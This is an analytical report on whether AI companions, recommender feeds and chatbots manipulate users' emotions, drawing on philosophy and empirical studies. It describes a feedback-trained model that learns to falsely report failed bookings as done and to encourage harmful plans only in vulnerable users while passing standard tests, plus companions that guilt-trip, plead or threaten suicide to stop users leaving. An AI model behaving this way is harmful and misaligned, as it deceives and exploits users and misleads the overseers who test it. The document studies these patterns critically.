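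Vlad, though critical of companions, gives the lonely user's side in a question: "why should I suffer from loneliness when I can choose not to?" Vlad answers that a free choice is not always a sensible one. That is true, but it is not much of an answer for people who have no better choice. Consider a widower of 84 who can no longer drive and whose town has closed its day centre. If someone took away his companion app, the day centre would stay closed and his evenings would be worse. To leave him lonely so that other people feel more pressure to reopen it would be to use his misery as a campaign tool, and he would get nothing in return if the campaign failed. Food banks raise the same problem. They may make it easier for a government to ignore poverty, but few people think the right response is to let families go hungry until it stops. (This argument goes further than Vlad's question does.)

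Muldoon and Parke mainly criticise companies, and we can agree with much of what they say without wanting to take the app from the widower. He is roughly like Sisyphus, since his loneliness accurately reflects his situation but can't do much to help him change it. A woman of 24 who has just moved to a new city is more like the man in Short Hills. If she is lonely enough on a Thursday evening, she may go to the choir down the road, and by Christmas she may have friends. She could therefore lose much more than he would by spending that evening hour being comforted by the app. Engineered contentment seems most worth having for people who can't change their circumstances, or who are too unhappy to try, and least worth having for people whose discomfort was about to prompt them to make a change.

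### Adaptive preferences

But people are often wrong about what they could change. The widower may never have asked whether a neighbour would drive him to the next town. After a while he may stop wanting to go, and his contentment will look like proof that he has all he needs.

This would be an adaptive preference, like the fox's low opinion of the grapes he can't reach. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster distinguished adaptive preferences from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might. The fox doesn't decide to stop wanting the grapes or notice that his opinion of them has changed. The economist Amartya Sen argued similarly against judging people's lives by how satisfied they are, since people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may learn to take pleasure in very little.

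Engineered contentment doesn't have to change what people want. A painkiller makes a broken leg hurt less, but the patient still wants a doctor to set it. Similarly, the widower might feel better after an evening with his AI companion and still want the day centre back. The danger is that the comfort gradually changes what he wants, so that he stops missing people and concludes he never liked them much.

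One way to find out is to offer him what he has stopped asking for. If the day centre reopened and he went gladly, his preference had not adapted very far. If he stayed at home, we still couldn't be sure, because he might have discovered that he enjoys peace and quiet. It would help to know whether he felt the same after going two or three times. The trial in which ChatGPT users became keener to confide in AI leaves a similar doubt, because the researchers asked participants about their preferences but did not offer them a good human listener and see which they chose.

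### How to tell whether comfort reduces the will to change

The evidence doesn't settle the matter. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery made people less willing to make amends but a warm tone did not, so comfort itself doesn't seem to be the cause. Replika users temporarily wanted more company, which is the opposite of what Muldoon and Parke would expect, but that doesn't show that they went out to find it.

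A better trial would measure what people do. Researchers could recruit lonely people who live near a club or choir and give everyone a free place in it. They could randomly assign some people to a comforting companion, others to an equally talkative chatbot that keeps to neutral subjects, and the rest to neither. If both chatbot groups attended less often than the third group, the reason would probably be that chatting takes up their time. If only the people with the comforting companion attended less often, comfort would be the better explanation, especially if they began attending more after the researchers took the companion away.

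Kramer's cases suggest instead that comfort gives people the confidence to walk into a room of strangers. The researchers should therefore compare people who were desperately lonely at the start with those who were only a little lonely, because an average could hide opposite effects in the two groups. A similar trial could test the effect on people in bad jobs by counting their complaints and applications for new jobs.

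The effect on society would be harder to measure. Researchers could ask the same participants to sign a petition to reopen a local day centre and count the signatures. A social media company could do this on a much larger scale by randomly giving some users a more soothing feed. But comfort might also help bad conditions persist without changing what any lonely person wants or does. A town council that has to save money might cancel its visiting service for old people because an app is cheaper, and researchers would have to look at the council's budget to detect that.

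## What changes when someone else controls the dose?

People who defend mood enhancement usually have in mind an adult who knows what the drug is, wants it to affect their mood and can stop taking it. DeGrazia's defence of self-creation depends on these conditions, and so does the view that Larry, the car salesman, wrongs nobody by taking fluoxetine. Few real patients meet them exactly, since a doctor sets the dose and nobody fully understands how SSRIs work. But Larry would at least know that he was taking something for his mood, and each capsule would contain the same amount.

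The salesman in Kramer's example, whose boss sends him away until his medication level is adequate, at least knows what his boss wants him to take and why. A man scrolling through a feed has not asked for a different mood, and the company can change how much upsetting or cheerful material he sees without telling him. A chatbot user knows she is talking to a chatbot and may want comfort from it, but the company decides how it responds and can change that overnight.

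### Facebook's experiment on emotional posts

For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the emotional content of 689,003 people's news feeds without telling them. The experiment tested whether people catch emotions from their friends' posts, as they do in person. Adam Kramer of Facebook (not the psychiatrist Peter Kramer), Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the results in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*.

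The researchers ran two parallel experiments. In one, the system hid some of the friends' posts that contained positive words from users' feeds, and in the other it hid some that contained negative words. Each of these posts had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden whenever the user loaded the feed, though it stayed on the friend's own page. For control groups, the system hid a similar share of posts at random. Software then counted the positive and negative words in what users themselves wrote that week.

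| Posts that Facebook hid | Change in users' positive words | Change in users' negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.1 percentage points | +0.04 percentage points |
| Negative | +0.06 percentage points | −0.07 percentage points |

The largest of these changes is about one word in a thousand, or 0.02 standard deviations. The researchers could detect it only because they had 122 million words to count. Hiding positive posts had a more noticeable effect on how much people wrote, reducing it by about 3%.

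The study also measured what people wrote, not how they felt. Someone who sees few cheerful posts may feel no worse but hold back a cheerful post of their own because it seems out of place. The researchers replied that copying can't be the whole explanation, because people who saw fewer negative posts also wrote more positive words. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show that anyone's mood changed.

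### Did Facebook's users consent?

According to the paper, users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided that its ethics rules for human research did not apply, because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. The journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, later wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the federal rules on research with human subjects. But he added that its methods "may have involved practices that were not fully consistent" with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

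Facebook had a better defence than its Data Use Policy, namely that there was no natural feed for the experiment to interfere with. People can read only a fraction of what their friends post, so the news feed always leaves things out, and Facebook constantly tests new ways of choosing what to show. If hiding cheerful posts for a week required special consent, ordinary ranking might require it too.

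But people who let a company choose their posts haven't thereby agreed to let it test whether its choices make them gloomier, just as someone who lets a café pick the coffee beans hasn't agreed to an antidepressant in the cup. The tiny effect doesn't settle the matter either, because the barista in Douglas and Forsberg's example also used a mild drug. Facebook picked people by their ID numbers, so some of them were presumably depressed at the time, and the researchers could not be sure beforehand that the effect on them would be small. If ordinary ranking affects people's moods as much as the experiment did, that could be a reason to ask permission for both rather than neither.

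### Changing feeds with permission

Researchers can do this kind of work with consent. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign to install a browser extension that rearranged their feeds. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, participants knew their feeds would change but not whether they would see more hostile posts or fewer. Volunteers in a drug trial similarly agree to take a capsule without knowing whether it is a placebo. So people can consent to a change in their mood without knowing the dose, provided they have agreed not to know.

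After people had used their feeds normally for three days, a language model began scoring political posts for eight attitudes, including hatred of the other party and support for political violence. A post that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile. For the next week, the extension moved hostile posts far down some people's feeds and added more to other people's, while control groups kept their usual feeds. Between posts, people were asked to rate how they felt at that moment on a scale from 0 to 100.

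*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that people who saw fewer hostile posts were about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad than their control group. People who saw more were about 5 points angrier and 4 points sadder. Neither group's calm or excitement changed. Paroxetine also affected healthy volunteers' negative emotions more than their positive ones.

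The day after the experiment, the researchers asked how often people had felt various emotions while reading social media that week, and found no significant differences. They concluded that the effects were short-lived. But the question covered the same week in which the differences had appeared, so people may not have remembered them. Their views of the opposing party still differed the next day by a little over 2 points out of 100, so some of the dislike could apparently outlast the memory of the anger.

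When asked whether the extension had affected their experience of X, 74% of participants said they had noticed nothing, even though they knew someone was altering their feeds. An ordinary user, who has no particular reason to look for a change, is probably no more likely to notice one.

### Hiding hostile posts for users' own good

If hostile posts make people angry, a considerate company might hide them from everyone. Some encouraging evidence comes from an experiment on the social network Bluesky with an algorithm that limits the influence of a small number of extreme users (Northwestern University, 2026). People who used it saw fewer toxic posts and enjoyed the platform more than people whose feeds favoured the posts with the most engagement.

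Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) reported less encouraging results in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, which tested five friendlier ways of ranking posts on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people over six months. Hostility between supporters of the two American parties fell very slightly, but people's wellbeing did not change, and they reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

In another trial, the friendlier feed seems to have done harm. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) followed 664 people, some of whom had an extension that hid toxic posts and comments for six weeks. In this group, symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar number of posts at random did not have this effect. The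 group with the toxicity filter also became lonelier. The researchers think that people learn what their friends are arguing about even from rude posts, and miss this when the posts disappear.

This is a surprising result from a fairly small trial, and the much larger study by Stray and colleagues found no such harm. But if the result is right, the people with the filter would have had no reason to blame it for feeling worse, because they were no more likely than anyone else to say that their experience of social media had changed. A patient who feels worse after starting fluoxetine can at least suspect the drug. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that platforms could label toxic posts instead of hiding them and let each user decide whether to look. This would be sensible even if their main finding is wrong, because it doesn't require the company to know what is good for everyone.

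### How a feed can make people anxious without anyone intending it

Facebook's researchers and the designers of these friendlier feeds knew they were changing what people saw for emotional or social reasons. A recommender system can also make people anxious without anyone wanting it to or knowing that it does.

Suppose a system can show a woman one of two kinds of content (the numbers are invented). With content A, she clicks 4 times a day and stays calm. With content B, she clicks 3 times on the first day, but it makes her anxious, and from then on she clicks 6 times a day, perhaps because she keeps checking for news.

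| Days | Total clicks from A | Total clicks from B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 40 | 57 |

Over ten days, B brings 3 + (9 × 6) = 57 clicks, so a system that maximises total clicks will choose B. A system that counted only the first day's clicks would choose A. Neither system has any information about how she feels, and the engineers may never find out either, because they see only a graph of rising clicks. If B were a cookery series that she found dull at first and then came to love, it could bring the same 57 clicks, and the system could not distinguish an anxious user from a happy one.

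The example works only if upsetting content brings more clicks, and it doesn't always. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) describes an experiment in which people spent about 9% less time on Facebook when a plug-in hid toxic posts. In their preprint, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in the time people spent on X, though The Decoder reports a slight fall with the cleaner feeds. In the study by Stray and colleagues, the friendlier rankings reduced time on Facebook and Reddit by less than half a minute a day and increased it on X by about as much. A company that wants clicks therefore doesn't always have a reason to upset people, but it may upset them without noticing.

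Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) examined the general problem in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Companies increasingly train recommenders by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries out choices and training favours those that lead to higher scores. If the score covers weeks of engagement instead of a single click, the system can raise it by making the user easier to engage. Carroll and colleagues call this an incentive to manipulate users. Whether an unintended effect can count as manipulation depends on the definition. They also point out that ordinary engagement measures don't account for such changes, so a system could completely replace a person's preferences and still appear to perform well as long as the person stayed engaged.

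Their remedy is to estimate how a recommender would change people before a company releases it, and to compare this with a change that seems safe. If *x* describes an item that a user picks, *u* describes her preferences after using the recommender, and *s* describes the preferences she would have developed in the safe case, the difference is

*D* = the expected sum of (*x* · *u* − *x* · *s*) over all the items she picks

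Each product is the value the user places on the item under one of the two sets of preferences. Suppose a man comes to value angry political clips at 8 out of 10, but would have valued them at 3 without the recommender's influence. Each clip he picks then adds 5 to *D*. For the safe case, Carroll and colleagues suggest estimating how people's preferences would develop if they saw items chosen at random, which is roughly like having no recommender.

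The researchers tested this on simulated users. A recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 35% worse than one that considered only the user's immediate choice. The second recommender scored 40% worse than one trained with a penalty for shifting preferences. Considering only the immediate choice therefore helps but doesn't solve the problem. The researchers say nobody has yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind happens in practice.

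Carroll and colleagues' measure concerns preferences, and it would have the same weakness if applied to mood. It detects how far a person has changed, but not whether the change was bad. It would have registered Tess's change from heartbreak to three dates a weekend as a large and suspicious shift. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will sometimes penalise harmless systems. But Tess wanted to change, and no record of clicks would show that. A company could ask users how they feel, as Piccardi and colleagues did, but it could then use the record of their moods to keep them scrolling as easily as to protect them.

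### Training chatbots on user approval

Chatbot companies can run into the same problem when they optimize for approval instead of clicks. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how badly this could go with the models of the time in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a version of Llama that had already had safety training and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some users, for example, wanted advice about a temptation such as drugs, and others wanted to book a trip.

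Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. When the booking software failed, users rated the model poorly when it admitted this, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through. It also learned to encourage users who said they wanted to do something harmful and liked encouragement.

Most people would probably not reward a chatbot for that, so the researchers also tested the advice setting with only 2% vulnerable users, whose background information suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise these users and encouraged their harmful plans, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. An antidepressant may suit one patient better than another, but it can't detect which patients are gullible and act differently on them.

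Ordinary testing could easily miss this. If a company tested the model on fifty random people, there would be more than a one-in-three chance that none belonged to the vulnerable 2%. Professional testers are probably even less likely to depend on a chatbot. In the experiments, the manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Adding safety examples to the training improved those scores but reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, and using another model to filter out bad conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

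The model was small and is now old, and the researchers designed the simulated users to give bad feedback, so we can't infer from the experiments how often current chatbots behave like this. But the experiments do show that a company can train a manipulative chatbot without intending to.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A milder version of this happened to real people. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

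OpenAI had changed several things at once, including adding a reward signal (a score that guides reinforcement learning) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, it gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the users' response. It later called this "the wrong call." By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and the next day OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

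A thumbs-up from a user in that trial means only that a reply pleased them. It doesn't mean that they want every later reply to please them more, or that they have thought about what this might do to their judgement. So their approval is weak evidence that they agreed to this effect, even though they were informed adults who tried the product, much like the people assumed in the defence of mood enhancement. Cheng and colleagues' participants also approved of the replies that flattered them, but the flattery may already have affected their judgement by then.

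OpenAI also pools its users' ratings, so other people's tastes in effect set the dose for a woman who disliked flattery and had never rated a reply. She got the same update as the people whose ratings helped produce it. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Someone who asked ChatGPT that weekend whether to leave her husband would have had no reason to think its advice had become less reliable since Wednesday.

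She was still better placed than someone with a feed, because she could ask the chatbot to be more critical or show its reply to a friend. After the update, many people could evidently see that something was wrong, while most participants in Piccardi and colleagues' study could not. But flattery is harder to notice in a reply that takes your side.

### What OpenAI says it trains for

When OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update, its own rules already discouraged sycophancy. The Decoder reported that a February 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, said they should act like "a firm sounding board" and not like "a sponge that doles out praise." OpenAI released the update about two months later.

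OpenAI still relies on its Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as the company's formal framework for model behaviour and says that more people should be able to understand AI and help shape it. Publishing the rules gives users a standard to hold the company to. But the Model Spec describes the behaviour OpenAI wants, and the events of April 2025 show that training can produce different behaviour.

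According to OpenAI's account of the failed update, the company chooses reward signals by considering whether replies are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like them. Making people feel better is not on this list, but a sad user will often like the replies that make her feel better. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company designed ChatGPT's default personality to be useful, supportive and respectful of different values, but that trying to be supportive can have unintended side effects. It also says that a single default can't suit the 500 million people who use ChatGPT each week.

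After the update, OpenAI promised to block releases over problems with a model's personality even when users like the new version, to add tests for sycophancy, and to announce subtle changes. These are good promises, and the announcements would give users back some of the knowledge that Larry has about his capsules. But a user who reads that the chatbot is now warmer learns little about how it will affect her mood after three months. OpenAI may not know either, because a brief test of whether people like a new version can't measure that.

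### A filter that users switch on

Designers can also leave the decision with the user. In *Learned Parametric Emotion Editing*, Rochi, Schubert and Gebhardt (2026) built an Android app that makes Instagram videos less stirring as they play. People often get round time limits and blocks because they find them coercive, so the researchers wanted to let them keep watching. The app adjusts properties of the whole picture, such as colour, contrast and sharpness, without altering faces or removing anything from the scene. Videos on the calmer setting look rather like faded photographs.

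A small neural network determines the adjustments. The researchers trained it to shift a picture's arousal, meaning how intense a feeling it provokes, by an amount they specify. A negative amount makes the picture calmer, and a positive amount makes it more exciting.

The filter's effect seems to be small. The researchers showed 54 people edited and unedited versions of 12 still images from Instagram. At the recommended strength, the average arousal rating fell from 4.55 to 4.36. Turning the images grey, as some phones can already do, lowered it to 4.19. That was not significantly different from the filter's result, but people thought the grey images looked worse. The edited images were also slightly less pleasant than the originals. Nobody has tested whether the filter calms people who are watching videos, or whether it reduces the time people spend on Instagram.

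In other respects, the app fits the usual defence of mood enhancement better than any feed or chatbot discussed here. Only the user can switch it on or off, although she doesn't fully control the dose because the prototype applies one fixed strength. The app shows when it is working, and it runs entirely on the phone, so no company can adjust it remotely.

Some objections remain despite her consent. If she leaves the filter on while watching a report about a famine, she may feel less distress than the famine warrants, and Kahane would object to a pill for the same reason. But she could at least switch the filter off and watch the report again.

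Rochi and colleagues warn that a company could use the same technique without people's knowledge to make videos more exciting and keep them watching. This would take very little new technology, because changing the number from negative to positive reverses the effect. They plan to publish their code, which should let other people check what the app does to a video, but anyone who wants the opposite result could use it too.

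## Where does emotional support end and manipulation begin?

If an app secretly made videos more exciting to keep people watching, most of us would call that manipulation. But a friend who lowers her voice and changes the subject when someone looks upset also changes how that person feels without saying so, and we call her tactful. Manipulation seems to fall somewhere between giving people reasons and forcing them, but so do many harmless kinds of influence, and philosophers disagree about how to tell the two apart.

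### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, "the covert subversion of another person's decision-making power." An influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* adds that online manipulation exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. A feed that shows more alarming posts late at night, when a user is too tired to stop scrolling, would fit this description. The definition is useful for AI systems because it may apply even when nobody meant to hide anything.

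However, some manipulation is obvious. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father, who thinks the city is too dangerous, spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. Janice can see exactly what he is doing, but she still feels so guilty that she cancels. If this is manipulation, then an AI companion that begs a user not to log off could be manipulating the user even if the user recognizes what it is doing.

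The definition also risks counting tact as manipulation. A host who steers the conversation away from babies because a guest has had a miscarriage hopes the guest won't notice. Defenders can fairly reply that manipulation must subvert someone's decisions as well as be hidden, but we still need to know what subverting a decision involves. *Autonomy and online manipulation* raises a further doubt by arguing that someone can manipulate a person who remains fully autonomous. If so, researchers have to test whether manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy rather than assume it does.

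### Leading someone astray

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant, and emotions should suit the situation. Someone acts manipulatively when they try to move another person's levers away from the settings they themselves think are ideal. Suppose Mary has to cancel a picnic with Peter and Paul. Paul, who dislikes Mary, tries to make Peter angry with her, though he knows that only disappointment is appropriate. Paul is manipulating Peter even if he tells no lies.

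This account works well for tact and therapy. Noggle says the same technique can be therapy or brainwashing, depending on which way the influencer means to move someone. A therapist who speaks warmly so that a terrified patient can think about a diagnosis isn't manipulating the patient, because the therapist is trying to bring the patient's fear closer to what the facts warrant.

But on this account, whether someone is manipulating another person depends on what he thinks that person should feel. Janice's father sincerely believes that she ought to feel guilty, so by this standard he isn't manipulating her. Noggle accepts similar results, including that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear does not manipulate people, though he wrongs them in other ways. An AI system with no view about what its user ought to feel could not manipulate her. We could apply the standard to the system's designers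 instead. If they know that users have no reason to feel guilty about logging off and write a script to make them feel guilty anyway, they are manipulating people. But training can produce the same message without anyone having written or wanted it, and then nobody would count as a manipulator by this standard.

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) describes another approach, which treats some manipulation as pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced the drug is a good idea but takes it to stay on good terms with him. An AI companion that sulks when its user wants to leave puts her under the same kind of pressure. This approach explains why nagging and emotional blackmail can count as manipulation even without trickery, but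 most of its supporters accept that manipulation takes other forms too.

### Indifference to reasons

Klenk argues that manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator may plan every word, but doesn't care whether those words help the other person see good reasons. Klenk now calls this indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because "careless" made people think of laziness. Influence is suspect if the influencer's choice of method had nothing to do with showing the person reasons.

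The same question applies to systems that have no intentions. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* extends the discussion to recommender systems and generative AI, whose influence may be unintended but not accidental. Suppose training reinforced a pleading reply because it made conversations longer, regardless of whether it helped users see reasons. The reply would therefore count as manipulative, even if it surprised the engineers.

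But much ordinary kindness isn't meant to reveal reasons either. A man who strokes his wife's hair while she is being sick isn't trying to show her anything. One solution is to apply the account only when someone is making a decision or a judgement. It would then cover Janice, who is deciding whether to travel, but not the sick woman. With this restriction, which is not Klenk's own, the indifference account seems the best of these for AI, because it covers guilt trips and systems without intentions but doesn't count most comfort as manipulation. But it offers little guidance on systems that soothe people when they have no decision to make.

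### What companions do when users say goodbye

Someone who says goodbye has decided to leave, so the reply is a good place to look for manipulation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to software. They did in 11.5% of conversations on Flourish, a wellbeing app, and in 23.2% on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. In the longest conversations, the share was over half.

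The researchers then had GPT-4o pose as a user on six popular apps. It exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving, and the researchers collected 200 replies from each app. They judged 59% of the replies manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five. Flourish, a public benefit corporation that sold no premium extras, had none. So a companion can let people leave without manipulating them, but one app is weak evidence that commercial motives explain the difference.

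The average includes some mild replies. The most common type suggested that the user was leaving too soon, which friends often do too. About one in eight of the manipulative replies was more sinister, such as the companion grabbing the user's arm or telling the user they couldn't leave.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot called Jessie for fifteen minutes and then send a goodbye. Jessie answered with one of six replies, and people could leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

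| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Seconds before leaving | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |

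Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reported that manipulative replies to a goodbye raised engagement up to 14-fold, but the baseline was low because people sent only about a quarter of a message on average after a neutral goodbye. Even the most effective reply kept them for about a minute and a half. However, they had only just met the chatbot, Jessie, and a companion app in regular use can repeat the tactic every night.

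The promise of one more thing made people curious enough to stay, and some of the other replies made them angry enough to answer back. Many were just being polite. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that 43% of people replied courteously, while 75% repeated that they were leaving. One person whose arm Jessie had grabbed offered to come back, "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST." Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed, though guilt might matter more to someone who has had the same companion for two years.

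The final column gives little reason to hope that customers will punish manipulative apps. The plea and the grabbed arm made people want to quit, but the teaser did not, even though it kept them longest and they rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A teaser can also be innocent. Jessie's would have been helpful if it had reminded the user of a question they forgot to ask, but it is manipulative if there is nothing worth staying for.

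### Companions that resist a break-up

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had dated an AI companion as young adults, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. One woman tried to leave a Character.AI companion that had become possessive and told her what to wear. It replied that it would kill itself if she left. She knew it wasn't real, but the threat frightened her so much that she is now afraid to try another AI relationship.

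Other AI companions kept users talking in less dramatic ways. When a student said he was tired of studying, his companion asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he ended up comforting it. One woman's AI boyfriend used to block her after arguments. She used up her free messages winning him back, then had to pay for more.

Chen and Hiniker call such features relationship-based deceptive patterns, meaning designs that benefit the product by exploiting people's impulse to build and look after relationships. They conclude that the companions are designed to hold on to their users. But the interviews and chats don't show why the companions behaved as they did. Another user had created the suicidal character, based on a mentally ill figure in a book, so its threat may have come from that description rather than a company's plan to keep customers. The company could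 still have prevented it. The study also can't show how often such things happen, because it had only 16 volunteers, some of whom had already posted publicly about their relationships.

An AI companion can make leaving hard without threatening the user. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford et al., 2025) quotes a Replika user who realised that the companion's existence depended on their conversations, and could then hardly bear to face it. The paper points out that relationships with AI have no natural end, but designers could supply one. Some Tamagotchis, digital pets first sold in the 1990s, would grow up, find a partner and move out. That ending gave a child less to feel guilty about than the pet's death from neglect would have.

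### When lying pays

Pahuja, Guo and Syed (2026), in *Sweet Little Lies*, use a mathematical model to show why a chatbot that profits from conversation might lie to users who are fine and tell them they need support.

In the model, the chatbot can tell whether a user needs support, but the user can't. The chatbot gains whenever she keeps talking. She wants to talk only if the probability that she needs support is at least *x*. Before the chatbot gives its opinion, that probability is *p*, which is lower than *x*, so she would normally stop. The chatbot's best strategy is to tell everyone who needs support the truth, and to lie to the others with probability

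*q* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *x*) / *x*

If the chatbot lied more often than this, users would stop believing it. Suppose that 30 users in 100 need support and that *x* is 0.5. Then *q* is 3/7, so the chatbot lies to 30 of the 70 who are fine. It tells 60 people that they need support, and half of them do, which is just enough to keep all 60 talking.

Pahuja and colleagues find that the lies leave users no worse off on average, because the benefit to the 30 who needed support cancels out the harm to the 30 who didn't. But they compare the lying chatbot with one that gives no useful information. On the same assumptions, an honest chatbot would keep only the 30 who needed support, and users would be better off than with either of the other two. The lies therefore deprive users of the extra benefit they could have had from an honest chatbot.

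Self-knowledge offers some protection. If users judge their own state correctly three times out of four, the chatbot can lie to only 10 of the 70 and still convince those who feel fine. This result comes from a model and isn't evidence that any company does this. But the temptation is familiar from psychiatry, where Kramer worried about "diagnostic bracket creep". A chatbot could likewise widen the definition of needing help one user at a time.

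### Five questions from the drug debate

Philosophers may never agree on a definition of manipulation, but the drug debate suggests some questions to ask about any system that changes how people feel. Combining them into a test for AI is this report's inference, since the people who raised them were mostly discussing drugs.

1. Is what the system says true?
2. Whose purpose does the change in mood serve?
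3. Would the effect survive the user's knowing how it works?
4. Can the user still respond to bad news, and leave?
5. Would the user endorse the change later?

A bad answer is a reason for suspicion, but some matter more than others. Deceiving someone or making it hard for her to leave is usually wrong in itself. Her ignorance of how a system works can be a sign of manipulation, but it may have an innocent explanation.

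A chatbot can mislead someone without saying anything false. Noggle points out that a manipulator can use true but irrelevant facts to crowd out the ones that matter. For example, when a woman is deciding whether to report her husband to the police, a chatbot could remind her of every kind thing he has done. So besides asking whether a chatbot's statements are true, we should ask what it left out and, as with flattery, whether its reply would have changed if the facts had been different. In fiction, though, a character's lines may be false without deceiving anyone.

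Kramer's example of the boss who wants a salesman medicated shows why it matters who benefits. But benefiting from someone's comfort isn't enough to make it manipulative, since therapists charge for their time. Motives are usually mixed, so a more useful question is whether a company would keep a comforting feature if it made people use the app less. *The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues) argues that a caring relationship requires a commitment to meet the other person's needs, especially when one side has more power. A company that would drop the feature lacks that commitment, even if the feature helps people now.

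One test for manipulation is whether an influence still works when the person knows about it. Fluoxetine would work just as well if Larry read the leaflet that comes with it. Many tricks stop working once they are explained. According to *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026), people who suspect that a companion is trying to manipulate them are less likely to keep talking to it out of curiosity. But the test can be wrong in both directions. A tactful change of subject may fail if the host explains it, and Janice still felt guilty even though she knew exactly what her father was doing. Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest that flattery can also work on people who recognize it.

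Wasserman and Liao thought that an authentic emotion should change when the facts do, and Kramer ruled out addictive drugs. Similarly, a user whose AI companion has soothed her should still be able to worry when her doctor calls with bad news, and to close the app when she likes. One could object that this standard is too high, because we can't easily leave people we love and wouldn't want to. But a mother has good reason to be reluctant to leave her son, because he needs her and may suffer if she goes. A companion that only appears to need its user makes her reluctant to leave without giving her that reason to stay.

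**Later endorsement.** What people want at the time is not always a good guide. Knox and colleagues give the example of handing a cigarette to someone who wants one but also wants to quit. DeGrazia's appeal to careful reflection resolves this case, but a system may have shaped the reflection as well as the desire. Tess judged Prozac by a standard that Prozac had changed. A woman whose chatbot has taken her side for a year may be grateful for it because she has come to expect to be in the right.

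We could ask her before she starts using the chatbot, or after a month without it. Neither answer would be decisive, because her earlier self may have been mistaken and a month may not undo the effects of a year's use. But regret is better evidence than approval. A system that makes people like what it has done to them will produce approval whether or not it has helped them, but it has no tendency to produce regret.

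### Consoling the bereaved

Suppose a man whose brother died a week ago writes to a chatbot at midnight that he should have made his brother see a doctor. The chatbot asks what his brother was like. It says that bereaved people often blame themselves, and that from what he has described, his brother had hidden the symptoms from everyone. These statements are true as far as the chatbot can tell. The conversation is for the man's benefit, and it could still comfort him if he knew exactly how the chatbot worked. He can still grieve, and he can close the app and ring his sister. A year later, he would probably be glad of the conversation. Any reasonable account of manipulation should classify this as support.

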